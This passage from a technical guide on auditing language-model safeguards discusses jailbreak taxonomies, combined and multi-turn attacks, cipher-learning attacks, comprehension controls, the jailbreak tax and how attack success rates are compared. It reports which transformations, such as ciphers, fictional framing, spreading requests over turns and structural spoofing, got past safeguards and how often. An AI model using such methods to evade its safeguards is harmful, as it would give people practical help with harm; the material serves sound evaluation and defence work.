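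Most of the attack types in Maple and colleagues' results have a counterpart in PIAtlas. Role-play corresponds to scenario framing, encoding to obfuscation, and a demand for a structured answer usually to output coercion. The two taxonomies differ more in how they treat mixed attacks. MLCommons puts each attack in one category, which makes it easy to balance the number of prompts per category. In PIAtlas an attack can have several labels, so a request in code inside a story counts as both obfuscation and scenario framing. This describes the attack better, but the categories overlap, so an auditor can't simply give each one an equal share of the prompts.

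Neither scheme specifies how finely to divide the attacks. PIAtlas classes character changes, paraphrases, translations and ciphers as obfuscation, so an audit with one of each covers only one of its six mechanisms, even though the attacks look varied when listed by what they change in the text. *Guarding the Guardrails* instead divides jailbreaks into seven families, including impersonation, persuasion and cognitive overload. Damianakis and Psounis, who designed PIAtlas, compared it with 44 earlier schemes and found that none of the 1,488 categories in those schemes required a seventh class. This is some evidence that the six are broad enough, but the comparison was not independent, and 709 of the categories described something PIAtlas leaves out, such as the attacker's goal.

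Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy leaves out attacks spread over several turns, which they treat as a matter of delivery. The MLCommons taxonomy omits them too, so an auditor could cover every category in both and still have no multi-turn test.

### Combining transformations

Attackers often use several transformations at once. The percentages for the six PIAtlas classes add up to about 190 for the benchmarks and 327 for the competition, so the average template combines 1.9 classes in the benchmarks and 3.3 in the competition. An audit that applies each transformation separately therefore tests simpler attacks than people attempt against a defended system.

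Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Twelve transformations give $12\times 11=132$ ordered pairs and 1,320 ordered triples. Bugnot and colleagues tested all 132 pairs by applying one transformation to the output of another. They called a pair successful if both changes were still recognisable in the final prompt and the pair beat each of its parts:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\tau_b\circ\tau_a)>\max\{\mathrm{ASR}(\tau_a),\mathrm{ASR}(\tau_b)\}$$

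Here $\tau_b\circ\tau_a$ means that $\tau_a$ is applied first. Only 5% to 14% of the pairs met both conditions, depending on the model, and none did so on all three. Often one change destroyed the other. When the first step scattered symbols through the text, the second step usually removed them or failed to work. In other pairs, both changes stayed intact but combining them gave no advantage. Putting a request in a story made several weak attacks more successful, but the combinations still did worse than the story alone.

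Even the 5% to 14% may be too high. Bugnot and colleagues calculated a pair's success rate only on the prompts in which both changes survived, but used all 520 prompts for the single transformations. If the surviving prompts were easier, some pairs would appear to help when they didn't. They also counted any improvement, however small. However, they combined the transformations mechanically, without adjusting the result to make the parts fit, as a person would. Their experiment shows that stacking transformations blindly is a poor way to build an attack, but it doesn't show that skilled combinations are rare.

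Scrambling characters barely works as an attack by itself, but Pratap and colleagues found a case where it may have helped other attacks. They tested SmoothLLM, a defence that makes ten copies of a prompt with random character changes and takes a majority vote on the replies. On Microsoft's Phi-4, their attacks, many of which used role-play, succeeded 38 times out of 100 with this defence and 24 times without it. The character changes may have weakened the model's refusals without hiding the request. The increase was the largest among 30 comparisons, and its p-value of about 0.03 was not corrected for the number of comparisons, so it could well be chance.

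A small audit can reasonably include one or two combinations of transformations that the expected attackers would use, along with each transformation on its own, so the auditor can see whether combining them adds anything.

### Single messages and conversations

To cover conversations, a transformation has to allow several messages, $\tau(P)=(P'_1,\dots,P'_m)$. The auditor can write them all in advance or let each message depend on the replies so far. A fixed script is easier to repeat on other models, but the auditor can't adjust it when a reply contains a question or changes the subject.

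Pratap and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on six open-weight models. They sent each model 100 single-message attacks, then held 1,000 conversations with each, spreading the request over four messages.

| Model | Single message, ASR (%) | Four messages, ASR (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 21.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0 | 75.7 |
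| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 56.1 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 59.9 |

They conclude that single-message results didn't predict multi-turn results for any of the six models. That is too strong for Granite, whose single-message and multi-turn rates are nearly the same. But four models, including the one that did worst in multi-turn conversations, were indistinguishable on single messages, while their multi-turn rates ranged from 5.0% to 75.7%.

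The comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from the extra turns. The conversations weren't paired with the single prompts, so one test may have had harder requests. A monitor that could raise an alarm was also running during the conversations, with no unmonitored run for comparison, though it probably made little difference because it missed 88% of the successful attacks. Cisco's tests, described earlier, also found large gaps, in both directions. An auditor needs both kinds of test for any product that allows a conversation. Cisco suggests reviewing a model by hand if the two rates differ by more than 15 points.

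### Held-out and renewable sets

Another way to prevent training on the test is to make new prompts for each audit. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) automated this in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They ran existing attack methods on 200 seed prompts against four small development models, which produced a large pool of transformed prompts. They then selected 500 that worked on as many of the development models as possible and used them to test other models.

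The selected prompts had an average success rate of 81.8% on ten models that weren't used to build the test, compared with 53.1% for a random selection from the same pool and 18.4% for the plain HarmBench requests. The success rate also didn't seem to depend much on which models were used in development. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the set without the Llama models, the rate on the larger Llama 3.1 70B changed only from 93.8% to 93.6%. This is mildly reassuring about the Qwen model that MLCommons used both to build attacks and as a target, although a rate so close to 100% leaves little room for a bias to show.

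Choosing the strongest prompts produced a set that covered only 77.5% of the original requests. The set was also worse at distinguishing models, because prompts that succeed against nearly every model reveal little about their differences. Confidence intervals did not overlap for 71.1% of model pairs, compared with 84.4% when Zhang and colleagues picked the best prompts for each request in turn. Picking prompts for each request covered every request and still had a 73.3% success rate, so it seems the better choice for most audits. With either method, selecting strong prompts makes the success rate a poor estimate of how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

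To see whether a new set would give similar results, Zhang and colleagues built another one with no prompts in common with the first. The two rankings of ten models had a Kendall correlation of 0.822. With $d$ for the number of pairs of models that the two sets rank in opposite orders, the correlation is

$$\tau_{\mathrm{Kendall}}=1-\frac{2d}{45}$$

since ten models make 45 pairs. A value of 0.822 means that four pairs changed order. An auditor could therefore replace the prompts and still compare models reasonably well.

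This is evidence that the results are stable, but it doesn't show that new prompts are enough to detect overfitting, because Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the first set and test it on the second. Both sets used the same requests and attack methods, so a model that had learned to recognise the style of those attacks might do well on both. An auditor who wants to detect this kind of learning has to hold back an entire transformation, preferably one that uses a different mechanism. In a private audit, the developer will want to see the prompts that worked to fix the problem, and the auditor will then need a new transformation to hold back.

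### Other kinds of model

The criteria depend on what a correct output is, so they change when the model isn't deciding whether to refuse. For an image classifier, a transformation must leave the main object the same, though the rest of the picture can change a lot. In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) altered the background, the weather, or the material and colour of objects in photographs. A language model that can read images proposed the edits, and an image editor carried them out. The language model then checked that the main subject was still the same and that the result looked plausible. An edit succeeded if the classifier scored a wrong label higher than the right one.

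Whether an attacker is realistic matters less here, since a snowy road can confuse a classifier without anyone intending it, but the edit has to be something that could plausibly occur. Keeping the meaning unchanged is still difficult. The instructions for 0.9% to 6.5% of the proposed edits named another category that the classifier knew, so the new label might have been correct. Song and colleagues counted such answers as failed attacks. Their search also needs the classifier's confidence scores, and wouldn't work the same way with labels alone.

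Physics allows much stricter tests. Peng and Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, tested models that estimate how much each power station should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost. They defined 13 ways to rewrite the description of a grid while leaving the physical problem the same, such as renumbering the junctions or splitting one generator into two. The right answer may then need translating back. If $T$ rewrites the grid $d$, and $Q$ restores the original numbering and adds up the split parts, the model $f$ should satisfy

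$$Q\big(f(T(d))\big)=f(d)$$

Each rewriting has mathematical conditions for validity, and Peng and Nair also checked a sample with a conventional solver. They rejected one case because the cost differed by about seven parts in a billion. No one could check a paraphrase that precisely. All 17 configurations they tested violated at least six of the 13 relations, although only two were trained models and the rest had random weights. They point out that one valid violation proves that a model depends on how the problem is written, but a pass means only that the test found no violation.

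Some useful transformations deliberately change the correct answer. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents that have to follow company policies. For example, a bank's agent may change an account only after the customer gives two correct personal details, so if a test leaves one out, the agent should refuse. In each of four areas, these transformed tests covered 13 to 46 policy boundaries that plain tests had missed. For any transformation, the tester needs to know how the correct output should change, and in a jailbreak audit it shouldn't change at all.

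### A worked choice

Suppose a company about to release a text chatbot is worried about fraud. The chatbot has no separate filter and can't browse the web or read files. A reply is harmful if it gives practical help with deceiving people for money. The attackers are ordinary members of the public who can copy ideas from forums, use a translation website and hold a short conversation. They can't program, fine-tune the model or pay for an automated attack. A reasonable small test set would have nine transformations.

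| Member | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Unchanged prompt | Gives the baseline |
| Past tense | Takes no skill and worked well on GPT-4o |
| Translation into one language the chatbot supports | Is free to use, and the auditor can check the meaning by translating it back |
| Fictional story | Was the strongest single transformation in Bugnot and colleagues' test |
| False professional reason | Adds persuasion, which attackers in the email competition often used |
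| Required format for the reply | Did well in Maple and colleagues' results and uses another mechanism |
| False reason and required format together | Tests a combination whose parts are also in the set |
| Request spread over four messages | Covers conversations, which single messages can't represent |
| Unpublished persona, written for this audit | Tests whether the safeguards work beyond known prompts |

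With 50 seed prompts about fraud and one attempt at each, the eight single-message transformations need 400 messages and the conversations need 200. The auditor should report the result for each transformation separately.

The set leaves out ciphers and scrambled characters because they did poorly on their own in Bugnot and colleagues' test and are mainly useful for getting past a filter, which this chatbot doesn't have. If the company added a filter, the auditor should put an encoding back in the set. The set also leaves out Li and colleagues' substitution rules, because these attackers would be unlikely to teach the model a new cipher. It excludes attacks that need hundreds of automated attempts because they belong to a different threat model.

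The test set leaves out structural spoofing, where the user types text that looks like an official instruction from the system. This is the hardest omission to defend, because anyone could copy such a prompt from a forum, and three-quarters of the templates from the email competition used the technique. It matters most when a model reads outside documents, which this one doesn't. If the company could send another 50 messages, structural spoofing would be the first thing to add.

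## Did the model refuse, or did it fail to understand?

When a model gives a harmless reply to a transformed prompt, it may have recognised a harmful request and refused it, or it may have misread the prompt and written something useless. An auditor who counts only harmful replies scores both as safe, although a later model that reads the prompt correctly may comply.

*SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of how often models comply with unsafe requests, counted nonsense replies as refusals. Most models couldn't understand encoded or enciphered requests, so their measured compliance fell by 15–68%. GPT-4o, which was better at following complicated instructions, complied 11–16% more often under two of the four encodings.

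### Harmless replies that aren't refusals

Translation shows the problem well because models read some languages much better than others. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with harmful prompts in English and six African languages, and classed each reply as jailbroken, refused or deflected (neither helping nor refusing). The average attack success rate was similar in English (15.8%) and the African languages (17.2%), but refusals fell from 78.1% to 62.7% and deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. In an extreme case, GPT-3.5 refused 56.3% of the English prompts but only 17.8% of the African-language prompts, although its attack success rate was about the same in both (39.9% and 38.1%).

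When a newer model understands more, some deflections can become harmful replies. On prompts written by Nigerian writers and translated into Amharic, Grok-3 deflected 50.2% of the time and Grok-4.3 27.4%, while harmful replies rose from 13.1% to 18.4%. But harmful replies fell in the other five African languages.

Deflection is only a rough sign of misunderstanding. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the English prompts, which it could surely read, so it was probably declining some of them. The labels are also less reliable in some languages. The judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with the majority of native speakers on 80% of the Swahili replies but only 57% of the Amharic ones.

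A more direct check is to ask the model what the request means. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested models that could fetch web pages. In a separate test without web access, they asked each model to summarise in English the goal of a harmful request. Four small models identified 99.2% of the goals when the request was in English, but between 10.0% and 48.4% when it was in one of four languages with less text online. When the same models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40.0% of a sample of their harmless replies were real refusals. In another 51.5%, the model blamed the language or gave an unusable answer. The 51.5% falls to 34.5% if vague answers don't count as failures. No person checked the program that sorted the replies. In the larger models, most harmless replies were refusals in every language.

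*AfriGuard* (2026) instructs its judge to label this kind of reply "incidental non-assistance" and give it no credit for safety. Any auditor can adopt that rule, but the judge must then infer why a reply was harmless, which is often unclear when the reply is short and vague.

### A control for comprehension

The auditor can avoid much of this guesswork by applying the same transformation to harmless tasks and checking whether the model can still do them. Li and colleagues measure four quantities:

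- $U_o$, the model's *utility*, or score, on harmless tasks as originally written
- $U_t$, its score on the same tasks after transformation
- $A_o$, its *alignment failure*, or rate of harmful replies, on plain harmful requests
- $A_t$, the same rate after transformation

A maths score and a rate of harmful replies are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. Li and colleagues instead compare how much each one changes, $U_t-U_o$ and $A_t-A_o$. They use the term *alignment–utility asymmetry* for cases where utility holds up while harmful replies increase.

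A simple calculation shows why $A_t$ needs the control. Let $c$ be the share of transformed requests that the model understands and $h$ the share of those that get a harmful reply. If the model never gives a harmful reply to a request it doesn't understand, then

$$A_t=c\,h$$

An $A_t$ of 10% could come from a model that understands every request and complies with one in ten, or from one that understands one in five and complies with half of those. The second model would become much more dangerous if its understanding improved. This reasoning assumes that a model can't comply with a request it doesn't understand, which isn't always true. In tests by Nawal and colleagues, small models couldn't state the goals of some requests in the less common languages, but still gave harmful replies to 53.7% of them. The models had been given a web page with harmful instructions, which may have been enough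 to produce those replies.

The harmless tasks should resemble the harmful ones. Exam questions have known answers, but they require precise reasoning that an open-ended request may not. So Li and colleagues also wrote a harmless counterpart to each of their 100 harmful test prompts, with the same subject, structure and approximate length. For example, a request for an article on trafficking endangered species became one on protecting them. On four models that had learned the cipher, success on the harmless versions fell by only 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points, while harmful replies to the originals rose by 51 to 64 points. Matched prompts are probably the best control for an ordinary audit, although someone has to check whether each reply does the task.

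### What models did once they could read the cipher

Li and colleagues tested four models with openly available weights and four commercial models. They used 100 held-out items from each of four tests: ARC-Challenge (school science), GSM8K (school maths problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and AdvBench (harmful requests). The main transformation was the letter-substitution cipher described earlier. A reply counted as harmful only if two judge models each rated it at least 3 out of 5 for harm.

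GPT-4.1 mini couldn't read the cipher at first, so its lack of harmful replies couldn't be used to judge its safeguards. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned it and the four open models on text in the cipher. The utility columns below show averages over the three ordinary tests, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Utility, plain | Utility, cipher | Harmful, plain | Harmful, cipher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
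| GPT-4.1 mini, before training | 85.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.2 | 77.0 | 13.3 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.9 | 57.9 | 3.7 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.7 | 49.4 | 18.7 | 69.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.2 | 37.7 | 3.7 | 67.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.3 | 50.6 | 80.3 | 78.0 |

After training, GPT-4.1 mini was almost as good at the ordinary tasks in cipher as in English, but its rate of harmful replies rose from 13.3% to 74.3%. Three of the open models had similar increases. Qwen hadn't fully learned the cipher. Its maths score fell from 75.0% to 4.7%, although this drop isn't apparent from its average. Mistral already complied with most harmful requests in plain English, so its rate had little room to rise.

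The effect also occurs in larger models. Under the same protocol, harmful replies rose from 2% to 63% for Llama 3 70B and from 11% to 67% for Gemma 4 31B, and no utility score changed by more than four points. The judges' labels seem sound, since a person who relabelled 100 of GPT-4.1 mini's replies in cipher agreed with the automatic label on 96.

### What this means for a black-box audit

Fine-tuning isn't possible with black-box access, and it also changes the model under test. It raised GPT-4.1 mini's rate of harmful replies in plain English from zero to 13.3% and cut its MMLU score from 79.3% to 62.7%. The 74.3% figure therefore describes the fine-tuned model, not the one OpenAI released. A tenth of the training data was harmful requests with harmful answers, which could themselves have taught the model to comply.

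Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet instead learned the cipher from about 10,000 tokens of examples in the prompt. This requires only black-box access and leaves the models unchanged. A tenth of these examples were harmful too, so Li and colleagues ran further tests with only harmless ones.

| Model | How it learned the cipher | Harmful replies in cipher, harmless examples only (%) | Harmful replies in cipher, one-tenth harmful examples (%) |
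|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning | 40.3 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Examples in the prompt | 11 | 43.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Examples in the prompt | 28 | 12.0 |

With only harmless examples, all three models still gave far more harmful replies in cipher than in plain English, where their rates were 1.7% or less. But Gemini's rate was about a quarter of its rate with harmful examples, so those examples probably caused most of its original increase. Claude's rate was higher without the harmful examples, perhaps because they had made Claude, or a filter around it, more likely to refuse. For an audit, the harmless-only condition is the cleaner test because it separates the effect of the cipher from the effect of showing the model how to comply.

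Two further experiments suggest that these models had learned to refuse requests in a particular form. When Li and colleagues added refusals in plain English to Llama's training data, its rate of harmful replies in cipher fell only from 40.3% to 38.3%. Adding the same refusals in cipher lowered the rate to 8.3%. In another experiment, which needed white-box access, they copied some of the model's internal activations for a plain harmful request into its processing of the cipher version, and harmful replies fell from 52% to 2%. So the model could still refuse, but the cipher version didn't reliably trigger the refusal.

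The format of the reply also matters. In the main experiments, the fine-tuned models learned to write out harmless questions in English before answering them, but to skip this step for harmful ones. When Li and colleagues required the step for both, Llama's rate of harmful replies fell from 40.3% to 14.3%, apparently because the decoded request triggered the usual refusal. When they dropped the step for both, the rate was 41.3%. An auditor who tells the model to decode a prompt before answering may therefore hide the weakness the test is meant to find.

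### Where the effect weakened or vanished

The asymmetry also appeared with the other substitution rules and with reversed text. Reversed text raised Gemini's rate of harmful replies from 1.0% to 23.3% and lowered its utility by at most 6.6 points. The asymmetry was much weaker in three-turn conversations. After Llama learned the cipher from harmless data alone, its rate of harmful replies was 12.7% in plain English and 15.3% in cipher.

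Li and colleagues added random errors to the cipher to find out when the effect disappears. When they deleted or replaced characters at a 40% rate, Llama looked safe again because it could no longer decipher the text. It gave harmful replies only 0.7% of the time, but it also scored below 3% on every ordinary test.

Adding extra characters at the same rate again cut the ordinary scores almost to zero, but 36.0% of the replies were still harmful. At a 30% error rate, Llama's exam scores were close to zero, yet a human reader judged 37% of its replies to the harmful requests and 28% of its replies to the matched harmless requests to be coherent and on topic. The model could evidently get the gist of a request without the detail it needed to answer an exam question, so a failed exam is weak evidence that a model hasn't understood.

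Newer commercial systems sometimes refused the format itself. GPT-5.3 Instant answered 70% of the harmful cipher prompts with a refusal in plain English and complied with only 1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned empty replies that the provider's system marked as refusals. These refusals may well protect users, but they don't show that the model can distinguish harmful cipher prompts from harmless ones. If a system refuses both, its low score on harmless tasks comes from the blocked format and should count as over-refusal.

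### Does a bypassed model still give good help?

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give a bad answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much ability a model loses when a jailbreak works. It is hard to grade the quality of instructions for a weapon, so they made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and checked whether those were correct. They define the jailbreak tax as

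$$\mathrm{JTax}=\frac{\mathrm{BaseUtil}-\mathrm{JailUtil}}{\mathrm{BaseUtil}}$$

where BaseUtil is the original model's accuracy and JailUtil is its accuracy on the questions for which the jailbreak got an answer. If accuracy drops from 80% to 40%, the tax is 50%.

The tax varied widely between techniques. It was as high as 92% for some, which encouraged the belief that jailbreaks usually spoil the answers, but almost zero for showing the model many examples of compliance. The tax was largest for techniques in which another language model rewrote the prompt. The rewriting may have changed or dropped details of the question, in which case part of the tax came from altering the question's meaning.

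Zhu and colleagues, at Anthropic, found much smaller losses in stronger models. They applied 28 techniques, 19 of them ciphers, to harmless questions from five science benchmarks. Most techniques came from people who had been trying to break Anthropic's deployed safeguards. For each technique, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The table compares the weakest model's accuracy with that of the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort.

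| Subject of the benchmark | Haiku 4.5, plain (%) | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken (%) | Opus 4.6, plain (%) | Opus 4.6, jailbroken (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Virology | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| DNA cloning | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

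Most of Opus's 7.7% average loss came from DNA cloning, where the ciphers turned long questions into enormous prompts. On the other four benchmarks it lost about 3.5%. Much of the difference between models arose because the stronger ones could decode ciphers that Haiku couldn't. Techniques that left the question unchanged reduced accuracy less. With one attack, which adds a string found by automated search, Opus lost only 2% of its accuracy, and the attack got past Anthropic's deployed filters 92–100% of the time.

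These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the models and techniques were different. But they mean that a developer can't assume a jailbreak will ruin the answer. The evidence is limited because all the models came from one company, the tests used harmless science in place of dangerous work, and most of the 28 techniques no longer get past the deployed filters. Jailbreaks may also hurt performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test of a research agent, nine techniques reduced the score by 40% on average, although the agent often went back to plain text when told to keep using a cipher.

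### Reading the two measurements together

The harmless tasks show whether the model understood the prompts, and they also give a rough measure of how much of the model's ability an attacker would keep. An auditor can interpret the results alongside the harmful replies as follows.

| | Few harmful replies after transformation | Many harmful replies after transformation |
|---|---|---|
| **Utility stays close to its plain level** | The safeguards held against this transformation. | The safeguards failed, and the attacker keeps a capable model. |
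| **Utility falls sharply** | The result says little about the safeguards. The model may not have understood, or the system may have blocked the format. | The safeguards failed, but the answers may be poor, or the harmless tasks may have been too hard to show what the model understood. |

GPT-4.1 mini moved from the bottom-left cell to the top-right after it learned the cipher. Llama was in the bottom-right cell when the cipher had extra characters. The boundary between the rows is a matter of judgement, so the auditor should choose it before seeing the results and report all four numbers.

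The models with negative gaps in MLCommons v1.0 belong in the left column, but the benchmark had no comprehension control, so their row is unknown. For a result in the bottom-left cell, the auditor can look for refusals among the replies to harmless tasks, or try an easier version of the transformation that the model can read. If neither settles the question, the auditor should report the result as inconclusive and repeat the test when the developer has a model that reads better.

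## What does an attack success rate measure, and when can two be compared?

An attack success rate (ASR) estimates $\alpha$, the probability that an attack on a randomly drawn harmful request succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs are worth comparing if the probabilities they estimate measure the same thing and both estimates are good.

Chouldechova and colleagues liken some comparisons in widely cited jailbreak research to a badly designed drug trial. If researchers compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, the new drug could look better just because its patients had less time to die. Adding more patients wouldn't fix the problem, and no reasonable medical study would make such a comparison.

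A single harmful reply proves that a safeguard can fail, so an audit can be useful without reporting an attack success rate. Problems arise when someone uses the rate to argue that one system is safer than another.

### One attempt or many

Because the rate usually counts seed prompts and not attempts, one harmful reply in 100 tries at a request is a full success. With $K$ replies $R_{i1},\dots,R_{iK}$ to each of $n$ seed prompts, the rate is

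$$\mathrm{ASR@}K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{k\le K}J(R_{ik};P_i)$$

If each attempt on a seed independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. A larger $K$ therefore raises the rate even if the attack is no better.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. That paper introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the prompt alone and varies the settings that control how random the replies are. It reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 0.31 for GCG, an attack that uses gradients to find a string to add to the prompt. But Generation Exploitation had 392 replies to choose from for each request (eight at each of 49 settings), while GCG had one reply, produced after 500 steps of search. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, the chance that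 at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%. The two rates measure success over different numbers of replies, so we can't tell from them which attack is better. A fairer test would have let GCG try 392 of the strings it found during its search.

When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 replies at every setting, the single-attempt success rate on the 13B model stayed at about 20%, except at the most random settings. The rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily with randomness. Increasing randomness hardly changed the average risk but spread it over more requests.

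Suppose, for example, that one system always complies with 20 requests out of 100 and never with the rest, while another has a 20% chance of complying with any request each time it is asked. Both have an ASR@1 of 20%. After 50 attempts per request, the first system's success rate is still 20%, while the second's is almost 100%.

The number of attempts allowed can change which of two attacks has the higher success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two attacks on Vicuna 7B, an older open model. An attack that sets the request in nested stories succeeded on 32% of requests with one reply each, and an attack that repeatedly rewrites the prompt succeeded on 64% with up to 25 replies. When both could use up to five replies, the nested-story attack succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The rewriting attack also went from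 five separate searches to one, so the change may not be due only to the number of replies.

Some researchers use a stricter rule instead. *The Great Pretender* (2026) checks whether an attack's success repeats over $k$ evaluations, and warns that the rate can fall sharply as $k$ grows because lucky successes no longer count. The two rules can give very different results. A prompt that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of working at least once in ten attempts, but only a 0.1% chance of working all ten times. The looser rule suits an attacker who can keep trying and needs only one answer, while the stricter one is more relevant to a prompt that people share and expect to work.

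### Repeating the plain prompt

The repeated plain prompts described earlier reached 0.83 on Llama 2 7B Chat after 50 replies each. In the study that supplied those prompts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 0.88 on the same model, also with about 50 attempts, and most of the others scored below 0.6. Repeating a plain prompt may therefore have worked better than most of the jailbreaks. However, the two results were scored by different judges, and Chouldechova and colleagues only expect that the judges would largely agree. Chouldechova and colleagues also used a temperature of 2.0, which makes replies far more random than usual.

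Nguyen and colleagues found a weaker version of the effect under more ordinary conditions. They sent 50 plainly harmful requests to the same Llama model 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. With one reply per request, none of their three judges found a success. With 100 replies per request, the success rate was 50% according to the strictest judge, a language model that scored how specific and convincing each reply was. One of the researchers read the replies and informally estimated the rate at roughly 42%. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

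Best-of-N, an attack that makes a small random change to the prompt on each attempt, is a stronger baseline. If an elaborate jailbreak can't beat it with the same number of attempts, the jailbreak's extra complexity probably adds little to its success rate.

### Average, best and union

An attack with several adjustable settings has many variants, and an auditor can combine their results in three common ways. The *mean* is the average rate across all variants. The *best-variant* rate is the rate of the most successful variant. The *union* is the share of seed prompts for which at least one variant worked. Published papers don't name these rates consistently. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "Top-1" means a union in one study and a best-variant rate in another.

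Carsten Maple, who also led the MLCommons benchmark, argued with two colleagues in May 2026 that a paper should report all three. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose a measure of how far the best result is from a typical one:

$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{mean}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}}}$$

This *Variant Sensitivity Measure* (VSM) is zero when all variants do equally well and close to one when only a few work. They call the union rate *Union Coverage*. Their rule is to list every variant tested with its success rate, and to report the best rate, the mean, the VSM and the Union Coverage.

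The experiment tested two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests. PAIR uses a second language model to revise the prompt in response to the target's replies. The experiment included nine variants of PAIR, which combined three sets of instructions with up to three rounds of revision. Bijection learning teaches the target a letter cipher through examples, and its 36 variants used different ciphers and numbers of examples.

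| Attack and target | Best (%) | Mean (%) | Union (%) | VSM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69 | 39.7 | 88 | 0.425 |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75 | 51.6 | 93 | 0.312 |
| Bijection, Mistral 7B | 81 | 15.9 | 100 | 0.803 |
| Bijection, Qwen3 0.6B | 52 | 7.1 | 85 | 0.864 |
| Bijection, Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 2.7 | 43 | 0.842 |

On Llama, the best single variant of bijection learning worked on 17% of requests, but someone who tried all 36 variants would have succeeded on 43%. An auditor who reported only the best variant would therefore understate the model's vulnerability, and if the developer blocked only that variant, many of those requests would still succeed with the others.

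The argument for focusing on the best rate is that attackers will use whatever works best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal agree that this rate is worth reporting, but argue that an attacker can switch variants when one fails. Both points are reasonable, and the choice of rate depends on the threat model. The union describes an attacker who tries every variant on the list, while the mean describes one who picks a variant at random.

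All three figures need careful interpretation. The union allows one attempt per variant, so the 36 bijection variants amount to 36 attempts. The study didn't run the best variant 36 times for comparison, so some of the gain may come from repetition. The best rate is slightly inflated when the auditor picks the best variant on the same prompts used to report its rate. Useless variants lower the mean and raise the VSM.

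In the bijection results, the highest attack success rate on all three models came from a setting that, by the paper's definition, left all 26 letters unchanged, so the cipher didn't disguise anything. Mistral's 81% may mostly reflect how often it answers plain requests, but the study gives no rate for the unmodified prompts.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose the attempts and the combining rule are the same for two systems. Their rates can still be misleading because a judge makes two kinds of mistake. Let the *true-positive rate* (TPR) be the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) the share of harmless replies that it flags. With one attempt per seed, a flagged reply is either harmful and correctly caught, which has probability $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha$, or harmless and wrongly flagged, which has probability $\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$.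 The expected rate is the sum:

$$E[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

For a system with strong safeguards, false positives can far outnumber real failures. If $\alpha$ is 1%, TPR is 0.90 and FPR is 0.05, the expected measured rate is 5.85%, and about 85% of the flagged replies are harmless.

Even a judge that is equally accurate on two systems can make one look worse. Chouldechova and colleagues consider two systems with the same true rate, $\alpha=0.5$, and a judge that labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. On one system the judge tends to flag too much, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30. On the other it tends to miss harm, with a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16. The expected rates are

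$$0.90(0.5)+0.30(0.5)=0.60,\qquad 0.76(0.5)+0.16(0.5)=0.46$$

The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge.

Judges behave differently on different systems, so the choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable. In one case that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a judge built on ChatGPT.

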